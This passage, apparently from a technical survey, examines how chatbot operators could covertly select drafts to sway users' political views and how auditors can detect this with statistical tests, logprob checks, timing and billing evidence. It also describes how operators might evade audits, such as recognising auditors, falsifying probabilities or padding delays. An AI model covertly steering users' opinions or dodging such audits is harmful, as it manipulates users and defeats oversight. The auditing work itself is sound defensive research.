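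Selection also changes only some answers. Suppose that 20% of a model's drafts are as one-sided as those in the social media test and the rest are balanced. Best-of-4 with a perfect scorer would raise the one-sided share to 59%, so 39% of users would get a one-sided answer instead of a balanced one. If each of those users' views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, the average shift among people who ask about the topic would be about 0.07. That is twice the effect of the UBI prompt and a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

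Selection may be least effective on users who already disagree with the operator. Jakesch and colleagues found that when participants argued strongly for the other side, the model followed them despite the prompt at the start. To keep the suggestions on the intended side, they had to insert a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. An operator who relies on selection gives the model no such instruction. If a user has already argued against a policy, fewer drafts may support it, so the operator would have fewer suitable answers to choose from for the people it most wants to persuade.

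An operator could try to select for both stance and persuasiveness by keeping only the drafts on its side and then sending the most convincing one. If 20% of drafts took the favoured side, a set of 12 would contain an average of only 2.4 of them. The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments selected from all 12, so the operator's gain in persuasiveness would probably be smaller than the gain they found.

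Users might be less suspicious of selection than they were of the covert prompt, because the answers stay on their topic and the model has no instruction to persuade. This is plausible but untested. Velez and colleagues could test it on their platform by replacing the hidden instruction with a scorer and asking users the same questions about bias.

### Small average effects and large audiences

Selecting answers on one political topic would probably have a tiny effect when averaged over all of a chatbot's users. If one user in 20 asks about the topic and those users move by 0.07 standard deviations, the average over all users is 0.0035 standard deviations. Political questions are also uncommon. On Velez and colleagues' platform, about 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the 2026 midterm elections. They also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026,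 when elections or voting came up in 0.51% of US conversations with Claude and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. People who raise politics tend to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

Velez and colleagues say that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. Suppose that ten million voters ask a chatbot about a ballot measure, and that selection raises the share of supportive answers from 20% to 59%. Then 3.9 million more voters would get a supportive answer. If one in 100 of them changed their vote as a result, that would be 39,000 votes. The one in 100 is an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower, but a change too small for most surveys to detect could still exceed the margin in a close vote.

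The effects in these experiments faded over weeks. That would limit a slow campaign to change public opinion, but it would matter less for answers that voters read a few days before an election. An operator could select answers only during that period, which would require few extra drafts.

These two estimates are compatible. The average effect across all users is small largely because few of them ask about any one topic, but an operator trying to influence a close vote needs to sway only some of those who do.

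## Detecting selection with a trusted copy of the model

An auditor who can sample the unselected model can measure its stance rate p and check whether the live service's rate matches. If the operator runs an open-weight model, the auditor can run the same weights on another machine. For a closed model sold through a reseller, the developer's own service can be the trusted copy, though the reference would then include any selection by the developer. The auditor should also match the live service's system prompt, temperature and other settings, because a difference in any of them could change the stance rate even without selection.

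### The likelihood-ratio test

Suppose a model supports a new tax in 20% of its drafts, and an auditor suspects a retry loop that generates up to four drafts until one supports the tax, which would raise the rate to 59%. The auditor tracks a likelihood ratio, the probability of the live answers so far with selection divided by their probability without it. The ratio starts at 1. Each supportive answer multiplies it by 0.59/0.2 ≈ 2.95, and each other answer multiplies it by 0.41/0.8 ≈ 0.51. The auditor needs only the side each answer takes, since the rest of the text adds no evidence about a pass-or-fail filter. The ratio is about 200 if eight of the first 13 answers support the tax, and about 35 if seven do.

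The auditor reports selection when the ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100. Without selection, the average multiplier is 0.2 × (0.59/0.2) + 0.8 × (0.41/0.8) = 1, so the expected value of the ratio stays at 1 however many answers the auditor collects. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100. The auditor can therefore check after every answer and stop at any time while keeping the false-alarm rate within 1%. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the same threshold in a more general test.

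With selection, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by the KL divergence for each answer, and it has to reach ln(1/α). This gives a simple rule for the average number of answers:

answers needed ≈ ln(1/α) / KL

For a shift from 20% to 59%, the divergence is 0.365 nats, so the test needs 4.61/0.365 ≈ 13 answers. For a shift from 50% to 55%, the divergence is 0.0050 nats, and the test needs about 920. The rule slightly underestimates the average number of answers, because the last answer usually pushes the ratio past the threshold, but the true averages are below 16 and 940.

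If there is no selection, the ratio tends to shrink. The auditor can rule out a shift this large when the ratio falls to 1/100. This takes about 14 answers in the tax example and would wrongly clear a selecting operator at most 1% of the time. An auditor who prefers a fixed number of answers could collect 20 and report selection if at least nine support the tax. This test raises a false alarm just under 1% of the time and detects the retry loop 93% of the time.

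In practice the auditor won't know what rate to expect after selection. A guess that is too low adds only a few answers to the test. If the served rate is 59%, testing for a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 16 answers instead of 13. But guessing too high can make the test useless, because the ratio tends to shrink if, for example, the auditor tests for 59% and the served rate is 30%. A safer method is to keep ten ratios for ten possible served rates, some of them below 20%, and stop when their average reaches 100. If one of the ten rates is correct, this adds at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats to the evidence required, or about six answers in the tax example.

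### What makes the test more expensive

The auditor has to estimate the reference rate, which has been treated as exact so far, from a sample. With 600 reference answers, the estimate has a standard error of two percentage points when the rate is near 50%. Suppose the auditor records 50% when the true rate is 53%, and tests for a rise to 55%. The ratio would then grow even on an honest service, and would cause a false alarm after about 4,600 answers on average.

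The auditor can compare a sample of live answers with a sample from the trusted copy, allowing for sampling error in both. With fixed sample sizes and a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor would need about 1,300 live answers for a 90% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% if the reference rate were known exactly. If the rate is instead estimated from a reference sample of the same size as the live one, each sample must contain about 2,600 answers. Drawing ten times as many reference answers as live ones reduces the live sample to about 1,430. This is often the better choice, because reference answers from the auditor's own machine require only computation and do not count against the live service's rate limits.

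Labelling errors make the shift look smaller. If the auditor's classifier correctly labels 80% of the answers on each side, a true rise from 20% to 59% would show up as a rise from 32% to 55%, and the test would need 40 answers instead of 13. The auditor must use the same classifier for both sources, without giving it the source of each answer. Comparing live answers with a published stance rate from a different classifier could produce a false alarm even if the two distributions were identical.

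Testing many topics also requires stronger evidence for each one. If an auditor tests 100 topics on an honest service with a 1% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 63%. Dividing α by the number of topics keeps the overall rate at 1%. This raises the threshold from 100 to 10,000 but only doubles the answers needed per topic, because that number grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

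The auditor may also want to ignore small shifts that could come from differences in software rather than selection. With a tolerance of two points, a small shift to 55% is tested against 52% instead of 50%, which nearly triples the number of answers needed. The tolerance makes little difference for large shifts. The table applies the sequential rule to each complication separately, at an overall α of 1%.

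| Condition | Shift from 20% to 59% | Shift from 50% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Known reference rate, perfect labels | 13 | 920 |
| 95% of labels correct on each side | 16 | 1,140 |
| 80% of labels correct on each side | 40 | 2,560 |
| Tolerance of two points | 14 | 2,550 |
| 100 topics (answers per topic) | 25 | 1,840 |
| Selection on a random tenth of requests | 1,010 | 92,000 |

An auditor can find strong selection on a known topic in an afternoon, even with a mediocre classifier. A small shift, or a large one on only a tenth of requests, can take thousands of answers to detect.

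### Tests that compare whole texts

Most published tests check for any change in a model's outputs. Researchers designed them mainly to find out whether a company was serving the model it advertised or a cheaper substitute, such as a quantized version, which stores the weights with less precision.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare two collections of answers to the same prompts. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. If the two sources have the same distribution, answers from different sources should match as often as answers from the same source. The test statistic is the average match count within the reference collection, plus the average within the live collection, minus twice the average between them. To see how large the statistic could be by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between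 the two collections many times and recalculate it each time.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, for up to 50 tokens each. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. They then tested 31 versions of Llama models from nine companies, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some of the differences were as large as those between Llama and a different model.

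Repeating a prompt ten times could reveal that an audit is under way. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) collect only one live answer for each of 100 prompts from real conversations. They also draw 100 answers per prompt from a local copy of the model. They score each answer by finding each token's rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of those ranks. If the live model is the same as the local copy, the live answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores for that prompt. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the live answers' positions, one per prompt, depart from an even spread.

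Zhu and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of live answers with answers from another model and averaged each test's statistical power over this range. For a 4-bit version of Gemma, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the kernel test of Gao and colleagues averaged 0.21. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, both tests stayed below 0.1. The rank test detected hidden prompts that told the models to ignore their safety rules much more easily, with averages between 0.86 and 0.90.

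Detection can be very weak when only some of the answers are substituted. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the kernel test's power was close to 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Power drops because the test's statistic is a squared distance, so replacing only a fifth of the answers reduces its expected value to a twenty-fifth of what full replacement would give. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version of several models, but these did no better than chance at telling the original model's texts from the quantized version's.

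These figures do not show how well the tests would detect selection, because quantization makes small changes throughout a text, while selection can change one property a lot. Dilution would have the same effect, however, if an operator selected answers for only a fifth of requests.

### False alarms from honest differences

General tests can also detect differences unrelated to stance. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services that offered Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B, with random sampling turned off, and never got an exact match with their own local outputs. They attribute the mismatches to differences in serving software and to GPU arithmetic that can vary between runs, and warn that these can produce false results in the kernel test.

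A difference of one character can change a test's result. In an audit by Zhu and colleagues, the kernel test rejected a Mistral model served by Hugging Face in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the rejection rate to 21%. Without any correction, the rank test rejected the same service in 19% of trials.

A flag from a general test is weak evidence that a service selects answers by stance. Gao and colleagues' test flagged about 35% of the services they examined. Suppose one service in 100 selects by stance, and a general test flags all such services and 35% of the others. Only about 3% of the flagged services would then be selecting by stance.

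### Tests of scored behaviour and ideology

Richter and colleagues reduce each answer to a score between 0 and 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity. The trusted and live models answer the same prompts, and a small neural network learns from earlier batches how their scores tend to differ. The network then bets on the difference in the next batch. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies the total by the result of each bet. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, no betting strategy can make a profit on average, so the auditor reports a change when the total reaches 1/α. This extends the likelihood-ratio test to changes whose form the auditor doesn't know in advance.

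They tested the method on versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral whose safety training they had partly undone. With the limit on false alarms (α) set at 5%, the method detected even the least altered Llama version in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below that limit. When they used it to compare the translation quality of Llama and a specialist multilingual model, it found a difference in nearly every run after only 100 prompts.

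Richter and colleagues' test has a tolerance, ε, and divides each bet's payoff by e^ε, so the total grows only if the distributions differ by more than ε on the test's distance measure. They set ε by measuring how far the original Llama model's toxicity scores moved when they changed its sampling settings. An auditor could do the same for stance by running the trusted copy under several ordinary configurations and setting ε to the largest difference between them. For a yes-or-no label, the distance is never larger than the difference between the two stance rates, so ε = 0.02 permits any shift of up to two percentage points, and possibly larger ones.

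Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, test specifically for ideological steering. They ask a chatbot each of five open questions about politics or religion several times, before and after a possible change. The test converts every answer into an embedding, averages the embeddings from each period and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the periods to see how often chance would produce averages as dissimilar as the real ones.

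The researchers simulated steering by adding a religious belief or a belief in a political conspiracy theory to a short system prompt. In the conspiracy experiment, they told the model not to mention the belief explicitly. They also added a conservative Christian outlook to the long system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4. The test's accuracy ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 across the models and experiments. In total, it missed 10 of 454 biased prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons between identical prompts.

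These results come only from changes to the system prompt, which can affect every answer. Best-of-n would keep much of the original variety, particularly with few drafts. The method also compares a service with its own past, so it would miss an operator who had selected answers from the start. An auditor with a trusted copy can fix this by comparing the service with the copy instead. But the embeddings still contain much besides ideology, and Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even typos in a system prompt can cause a detectable difference.

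### Tests for resellers and tool choice

Two tests from 2026 use simple choices instead of long texts. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have consistent favourites, so the frequencies of their choices form a fingerprint. The auditor stores 1,000 reference answers to each of five prompts, then collects 50 live answers to each. For each prompt, the auditor compares the two sets of frequencies with a chi-squared test, and then combines the five results into one probability.

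Miao and colleagues tried the method on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it clearly separated honest service from nearly all of the 240 possible substitutions. For the four models in their cost analysis, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But changes in settings caused many rejections even when the model stayed the same. For DeepSeek Flash, instructions such as answering in lowercase or in JSON, a structured data format, led to rejection in at least 99% of audits. They say that their test cannot determine whether a different model, a retrieval system or some other part of the service caused a discrepancy.

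*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's choice of software tools instead. Each of its 20 tasks offers several tools that could do the job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email. The test compares how often the trusted and live models choose each tool over 50 attempts per task. It detected all 630 possible substitutions among 36 models, with no false alarms when it compared a model with itself.

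Tool choices were also less sensitive to harmless changes in the prompt. Wang and colleagues added three neutral system prompts to five models without changing their weights. The tool test falsely detected a different model in 1 of the 15 cases (7%), compared with 10 (67%) for the kernel test and 8 (53%) for the rank test. A system prompt of a single space made the kernel test reject three of the five models. The tool test was less successful at detecting partial substitution. It missed GPT-5.4-mini replacing GPT-5.4 once the real model handled 40% of requests, and GPT-4o-mini replacing GPT-4o once the real model handled 50%.

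An operator who selected only among written political answers would pass the tool test, because its tool choices would be unchanged. The test is still useful alongside a stance test. If tool choices match the reference but stances do not, the operator is probably using the advertised model, and something around the model has changed its political answers. The cause could be selection, a system prompt or a retrieval system, and the auditor needs other evidence to tell which, such as replaying an answer with the operator's seed. If an operator selects drafts that favour a commercial partner's product, however, the shift could appear in tool choices.

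### Adapting the tests to selection

None of these seven studies tested selection among drafts. Their experiments used other models, quantization, watermarks, further training, hidden prompts and changed settings. Selection would be easy to test with an open-weight model. Researchers could generate four drafts of each answer, serve the one that best fits a chosen stance, and count how many answers each test needs to detect the selection. As a control, they could serve one of the four drafts at random, which should leave every test at its normal false-alarm rate.

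Until someone runs that experiment, a direct test of stance looks like the best choice when the auditor knows which topic to examine. A general test has to allow for chance variation in every feature it measures. Suppose an auditor measures 100 independent features of each answer, and selection changes only one. At a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power, a chi-squared test on all 100 features needs about four times as many answers as a test on only the feature that changed. General tests remain useful when the auditor doesn't know what the operator is selecting for. An auditor who labels only whether answers support a tax would miss selection for answers that mention a particular company.

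Small changes can also turn the published designs into stance tests. Gao and colleagues note that their statistic can compare answers by whether they pass an automated check, instead of token by token. If the auditor replaces the check with a stance label, the test detects only shifts in stance. The auditor could also use the choice method of Miao and colleagues to ask the model for yes, no or undecided on a policy. But an operator might select only among essays, and the short answers would then look normal.

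The rank test works particularly well for graded slant. The auditor would replace the token score with a stance score and rank each live answer among the reference answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers only within a prompt would keep differences between prompts from being mistaken for selection. With a copy of the operator's scorer, an auditor could detect best-of-4 at α = 1% in about seven answers, since each would supply 0.636 nats. With a different scorer, the test would need roughly 17 answers under the earlier normal model if the two scorers had a correlation of 0.70 among drafts for the same prompt, and roughly 120 if the correlation were 0.27.

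### Selection confined to few topics or users

These sample sizes assume the auditor asks questions on which the operator selects. Suppose the model takes the operator's side 20% of the time on every topic, and selection raises this to 59% on one topic in 100. If the auditor spread questions evenly over all the topics and pooled the results, the rate would rise only from 20% to 20.4%, and detecting that rise would take nearly 100,000 answers. Testing each topic separately, with the stricter threshold for 100 topics, would take about 25 answers on the affected topic, or 2,500 in total if the auditor asked equally about all 100. Richter and colleagues similarly warn that their test is not designed to find highly isolated changes.

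Auditors can therefore save a lot of effort by starting with topics on which the operator has a motive to steer the answers, such as an election, a pending regulation or a competitor's product. They should choose those topics before looking at the answers. Otherwise they might test whichever topic looked unusual, and the false-alarm rate would no longer be 1%.

Selecting answers only for certain users raises the same difficulty. If an operator selects answers for a random 1% of accounts, an auditor needs about 300 accounts for a 95% chance of having at least one affected. If the auditor tests each account separately at an overall α of 1%, detecting selection on an affected account takes about 28 answers, or some 8,500 across all 300 accounts. If the operator instead chooses accounts by country or language, extra accounts help only if they belong to the targeted group.

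The auditor's questions must also look like ordinary traffic. If an operator recognises the auditor and turns selection off, the live answers will follow the reference distribution exactly, and collecting more of them will never reveal what other users receive. Wang and colleagues trained a substitute model to imitate another model's choices on 48 of their tasks. It passed on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones, which suggests auditors should keep some questions private and replace them regularly. Zhu and colleagues' use of one answer per prompt also makes the auditor harder to recognise, though they did not test it against an operator who knew the method.

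## Detecting selection without a trusted copy of the model

Tests against a reference need a copy of the model with no selection applied, and an outside auditor cannot get one for most commercial chatbots. The auditor can still measure how often the live service takes a given stance, as precisely as the budget allows, but cannot tell from the answers alone whether a selection layer produced that rate or the model answers that way by itself.

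### Why answers alone cannot identify the cause

Camargo proves this in a few lines. Let P(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y to a prompt, and Q(y) the probability that users receive it. Assume that users only receive answers the model could have given. The operator adds ln(Q(y)/P(y)) to the score of each answer before the software converts scores to probabilities. This multiplies the answer's probability by Q(y)/P(y), and the result is

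P(y) × Q(y)/P(y) = Q(y)

A second model whose own probabilities are already Q, with no hidden selection, gives users the same answers at the same rates as the system with selection. Users can't tell the two systems apart from any number of answers, because every possible set of answers is as likely to come from one as from the other.

Camargo's hidden layer adjusts scores and can multiply a probability by any factor, but choosing among n drafts can make an answer at most n times as likely. A retry loop with no cap can turn the model's distribution P into a target distribution Q exactly, provided Q(y)/P(y) never exceeds some number M. The loop accepts each draft y with probability Q(y)/(M × P(y)) and needs M drafts on average.

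These limits don't help an auditor who doesn't know P. Suppose 59% of a chatbot's answers support a new tax. At least three systems could produce this result.

| Share of drafts that support the tax | Drafts per answer | Share of answers that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 1 | 59% |
| 36% | 2 | 59% |
| 20% | 4 | 59% |

The three systems can also give the same answers with the same probabilities. Another model could give the same answers as the 59% model, but with each supportive answer about a third as likely and every other answer about twice as likely. That model would support the tax 20% of the time, and best-of-4 with a perfect pass-or-fail scorer would return every answer to its probability in the 59% model.

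Camargo separates detecting a difference in behaviour from attributing it to a cause. Different weights, further training, a system prompt, retrieved documents or new sampling settings could each explain the same difference. Better questions do not remove this ambiguity. For example, Camargo suggests asking a chatbot to compare brand A with brand B, then B with A, to see whether its recommendation changes. A consistent preference would rule out name order as the explanation, but the model could still have learned the preference in training.

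The proof covers only what an auditor can learn from answers without further assumptions. Camargo notes that token probabilities or open weights can narrow down the cause.

### Comparing a service with its own past

Kröger and Barkett propose monitoring chatbots for ideological steering by comparing their answers over time. An auditor who recorded a stance rate of 20% in June and finds 59% in September knows that something changed, but would miss any selection already in place in June.

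A change is also weak evidence of selection because services change often. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. For more than four months, they recorded the log probabilities reported for the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, about one endpoint in five would change during a three-month election campaign.

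The researchers asked some of the companies what had happened. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

Public records sometimes explain a detected change. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used prompts for which two or more possible first tokens were practically tied, so that even a tiny change to the model would break the tie. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. For one of these, Together AI's changelog confirmed that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven had no direct confirmation of this kind.

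An auditor could narrow down the causes of a stance change by tracking stances and first-token probabilities together. New weights, or a new system prompt for all requests, would normally change the probabilities that the service reports for "x". A new selection layer would not, because the model computes these probabilities before it writes a draft. If the stance changes but the probabilities don't, that suggests selection, retrieval or a prompt that applies only to certain topics. This inference is based on how the systems work, and none of these studies tested it.

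### Reported probabilities and observed frequencies

Other checks look for contradictions within the service at one point in time. They can reveal selection that was there from the start, but each works only if some part of the service shows how the model behaves before selection is applied.

Token probabilities are the most direct example. Suppose a service reports that the model will answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability 20%, but users get "yes" 59% of the time. The reported probability can replace a trusted copy in the likelihood-ratio test, which would again need about 13 answers.

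The same idea extends to long answers. The auditor chooses a set of words in advance, such as words that tend to introduce arguments for the tax. At each position in each answer, the auditor records the total probability that the service reported for those words and whether one of them appeared. Without selection, the number of appearances should match the sum of the probabilities, apart from chance variation. Selection would make words that lead to favoured answers appear more often than expected from those probabilities.

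No published study has used this comparison to look for selection, but Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, give an idea of how closely the figures normally agree. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o, to write lists of numbers that followed a stated distribution, and compared the average probability the model gave each number with that number's share of the finished list. The average gap was 0.04 or less for every model. They compared the figures within single lists, whereas an auditor looking for selection would have to compare them across many separate answers.

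An honest service can fail the check if the auditor ignores its sampling settings, so an auditor would need to account for them before blaming selection. Reported probabilities normally describe the model at temperature 1. In the earlier example, a "Yes" with a reported probability of 73% would appear 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. Services may also exclude unlikely tokens, which makes the rest more common. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) compares probabilities before and after such settings take effect to work out what the settings are. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, inferred similar settings from text alone, including for ChatGPT.

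Selection is harder to detect in reasoning models. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) explains that the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning written before it. A model might argue for the tax in half of its drafts and against it in the other half, then give its conclusion a probability near 100% each time. If the operator kept only the drafts that argued for the tax, users would nearly always see "yes", and the reported probability of "yes" would also be near 100%. The reported probability would match the frequency of "yes" answers despite the selection, unless the service also reported probabilities for the reasoning.

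Short questions can also miss selection that affects essays. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities can approximate how often each answer would appear over repeated queries, but only if the answer is a single token. Single-token answers may hardly vary. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), researchers asked models to answer "1" with a given probability, and over separate requests the models answered almost entirely one way or the other. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum temperature did not fix this. When answers vary this little, a selection layer has few alternatives to choose from, so agreement on a one-word question is weak evidence about longer answers.

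Many services don't report probabilities. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, and these 164 listed only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes ways to recover the full list through many requests, if the service reports a few probabilities and lets users adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Reported probabilities don't help if the operator falsifies them to match the answers it serves.

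### First words and one-token answers

An auditor who gets only text can compare short and long answers to the same prompt. Most services let developers limit an answer's length. With a limit of one token, a stance scorer has almost nothing to judge, so the service will probably return an ordinary draw from the model. The auditor collects many one-token answers and many full answers, then compares their first words. Without selection, the two sets of first words should have the same distribution, because a model draws its first token before the rest of the answer exists.

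Selection changes how often full answers begin with particular words if those words are related to stance. Suppose that 60% of supportive answers and 20% of other answers begin with "Yes". When 20% of drafts support the tax, 28% begin with "Yes". Best-of-4 with a perfect scorer raises support to 59% and the share of answers beginning with "Yes" to 44%. If the auditor estimated the 28% precisely from cheap one-token requests, they would need about 83 full answers for the likelihood-ratio test, compared with 13 if they could use the stance itself. If every answer begins with "The", this check can't detect selection.

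The auditor must limit the answer's length through the service's length setting, because asking for a one-word answer would change the prompt. The auditor should also compare first words only with first words. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the multiple-choice option that Llama2-7b-Chat favoured in its first-token probabilities differed from the option in its written answer 51.4% of the time, even without any selection. By contrast, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that the first token of a full answer matched a separately computed prediction in 97.4% to 100% of cases. Because mismatches still occur occasionally, the auditor should ignore very small differences.

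The closest published test looks for watermarks. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) studied watermarks that switch off when the model repeats a sequence of words the system has recently cached. They asked a model to choose between two fruits after repeating a random string. Once the string was in the cache, the model's choices followed its ordinary probabilities. They then cleared the cache before each request, so the watermark affected the choice, and compared the two sets of 75 answers.

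In the main results for three open models, the median p-value was 0.018 or lower whenever such a watermark was present. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The test found no watermark of this type in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. The test works because the same service has one state with the hidden layer and one without it. The one-token check relies on the same principle, but nobody appears to have tried it on selection.

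An operator could defeat the one-token check by generating full drafts, selecting one and returning only its first token. Short requests would then take as much computation as long ones. A service can also refuse very short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface. The auditor could then compare the first 16 tokens of short and long answers, but a scorer might be able to judge the stance of a 16-token opening. The check is unsuitable for models with hidden reasoning, because the first visible word comes after the reasoning.

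### The answer at temperature zero

Selection has almost no effect at temperature zero, so an auditor can ask a question once at that setting and several times at the service's usual temperature. If the temperature-zero answer opposes the tax and most of the others support it, selection is one possible explanation.

A difference between a model's temperature-zero answer and its ordinary answers only suggests hidden selection, because the most likely word at each step need not lead to the most common stance. Suppose an answer begins with "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 30% and "Probably not" 30%. The temperature-zero answer is "Yes", although 60% of ordinary answers are negative. Comparing many questions would help, since without hidden selection the differences should not all favour the operator's interests. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models' average positions at temperatures 0 and 0.7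 were strongly correlated, so large and consistent differences would be unusual.

Answers can also vary at temperature zero. On 78% of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) found prompts that produced more than one first word at that setting. They attribute this to rounding and other variation in how servers run the model. Many endpoints also behaved differently at exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, possibly because the software treats zero as a special case. An auditor could repeat the comparison at several low temperatures to check that the result does not depend on that special case.

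### A paired test that needs no reference

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) shows how to audit a service using only its answers. The test concerns relays, companies that pass users' requests on to a model's developer. Users often pay for high reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model work longer before answering. A relay could secretly lower the setting and keep the difference in cost.

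The auditor sends the relay the same problem twice, once at high effort and once at low effort, in random order, and a program scores both answers. If the relay lowers the high setting to the low one, it handles both requests the same way, so each answer is equally likely to score higher, a property called exchangeability. If the relay leaves the setting unchanged, the high-effort answer should score higher more often.

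The auditor assumes the relay is cheating until the evidence contradicts it. As in Richter and colleagues' test, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money, but here each bet stakes a fraction f of the running total on the high-effort answer. A win multiplies the total by 1 + f, a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Since the best value of f is unknown, the auditor averages the results over all values from 0 to 1. The auditor certifies the relay when this average reaches 20, which limits the chance of ever certifying a cheating relay to 5%. Seven wins in a row are enough, since they bring the average to 31.9.

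Zhang and colleagues could audit 20 of the 27 models they tried. Most of the others, including GPT-6 Astra, gave similar results at high and low effort on problems that a program could score. In controlled trials, the test certified every honest service and wrongly certified 3.7% of those that lowered the effort. Six of seven commercial relays failed at least one audit. Nine of the 20 failed audits suggested that the relay had lowered the effort. The other 11 suggested that it had raised the effort of cheaper requests, which can increase the bill.

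The test by Zhang and colleagues uses two requests that an honest service must treat differently. To detect selection, an auditor would instead need two requests that an honest service must treat the same but a selecting operator might not, such as the same question from two accounts, only one of which belongs to a group the operator may be targeting. A stance classifier would replace the program that scores correct answers, and the auditor would start by assuming that the service is honest.

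Suppose the operator selects only for the targeted account, raising support for the tax from 20% to 59%. The two answers then take different sides in 55% of pairs, and the targeted account gets the supportive answer in 85% of those. The test would need about 20 pairs at a 5% false-alarm rate, according to the formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Both requests go out at almost the same time, so ordinary updates to the model would affect both and would not cause false alarms.

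The adapted test can't rule out selection, because it only detects different treatment of the two accounts. If the operator selects answers for both accounts, or for neither, the two answers are exchangeable and the test finds no difference. A positive result would not prove selection either, since the operator could have given the two accounts different system prompts.

### Delay and billed tokens

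Generating extra drafts takes time and computation, and either can leave evidence. *Time Will Tell* (2024) found a strong correlation between response time and the number of tokens a model generates. An answer that takes much longer to begin than its length would suggest could therefore have been selected from several drafts.

A retry loop should also produce a more specific pattern, in which answers that oppose the operator's preferred stance take longer to appear. Suppose the loop generates at most four drafts, the scorer is perfect, the operator wants support for the tax and 20% of drafts support it. Users get an opposing answer only after four drafts, whereas supportive answers take 2.2 drafts on average. If each draft takes eight seconds, opposing answers start to appear after 32 seconds and supportive ones after about 18. An auditor could send one prompt many times and check whether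 the delay before the first word varies with stance. This prediction follows from how the loop works, but none of the timing studies discussed here tested it. Best-of-4 would not produce the pattern, because it always generates four drafts.

Delays have many innocent causes, such as busy servers, retrieval, safety checks and hidden reasoning. A reasoning model might take longer to reach one conclusion than another, which would link delay to stance without any selection. Caching also affects timing, because a repeated prompt gets a faster response. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used response times to detect that seven companies, including OpenAI, shared stored prompts across users. Timing can therefore reveal hidden processing, but an auditor who repeats a prompt must keep caching from distorting the results.

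Operators can also disguise delays. Zhang and colleagues built a relay that lowered the reasoning effort, then waited before replying. For Gemini 3 Flash, high-effort requests took 34.1 seconds on the honest service, 7.6 seconds on one that lowered the effort, and 31.6 seconds on one that lowered the effort and added a delay. An operator with a retry loop could similarly hold every answer for as long as four drafts would take, which would make the service slower.

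Billing offers similar evidence. If an operator charges for four drafts but shows one, the user pays for about four times as many output tokens as the answer contains. Hidden reasoning can also raise the bill, since companies charge for reasoning tokens that users may never see. In one of Zhang and colleagues' audits, one relay charged about five times as much as another for a low-effort request, apparently because it had run the request at a higher effort. An operator can also pay for the discarded drafts itself and bill only for the served answer.

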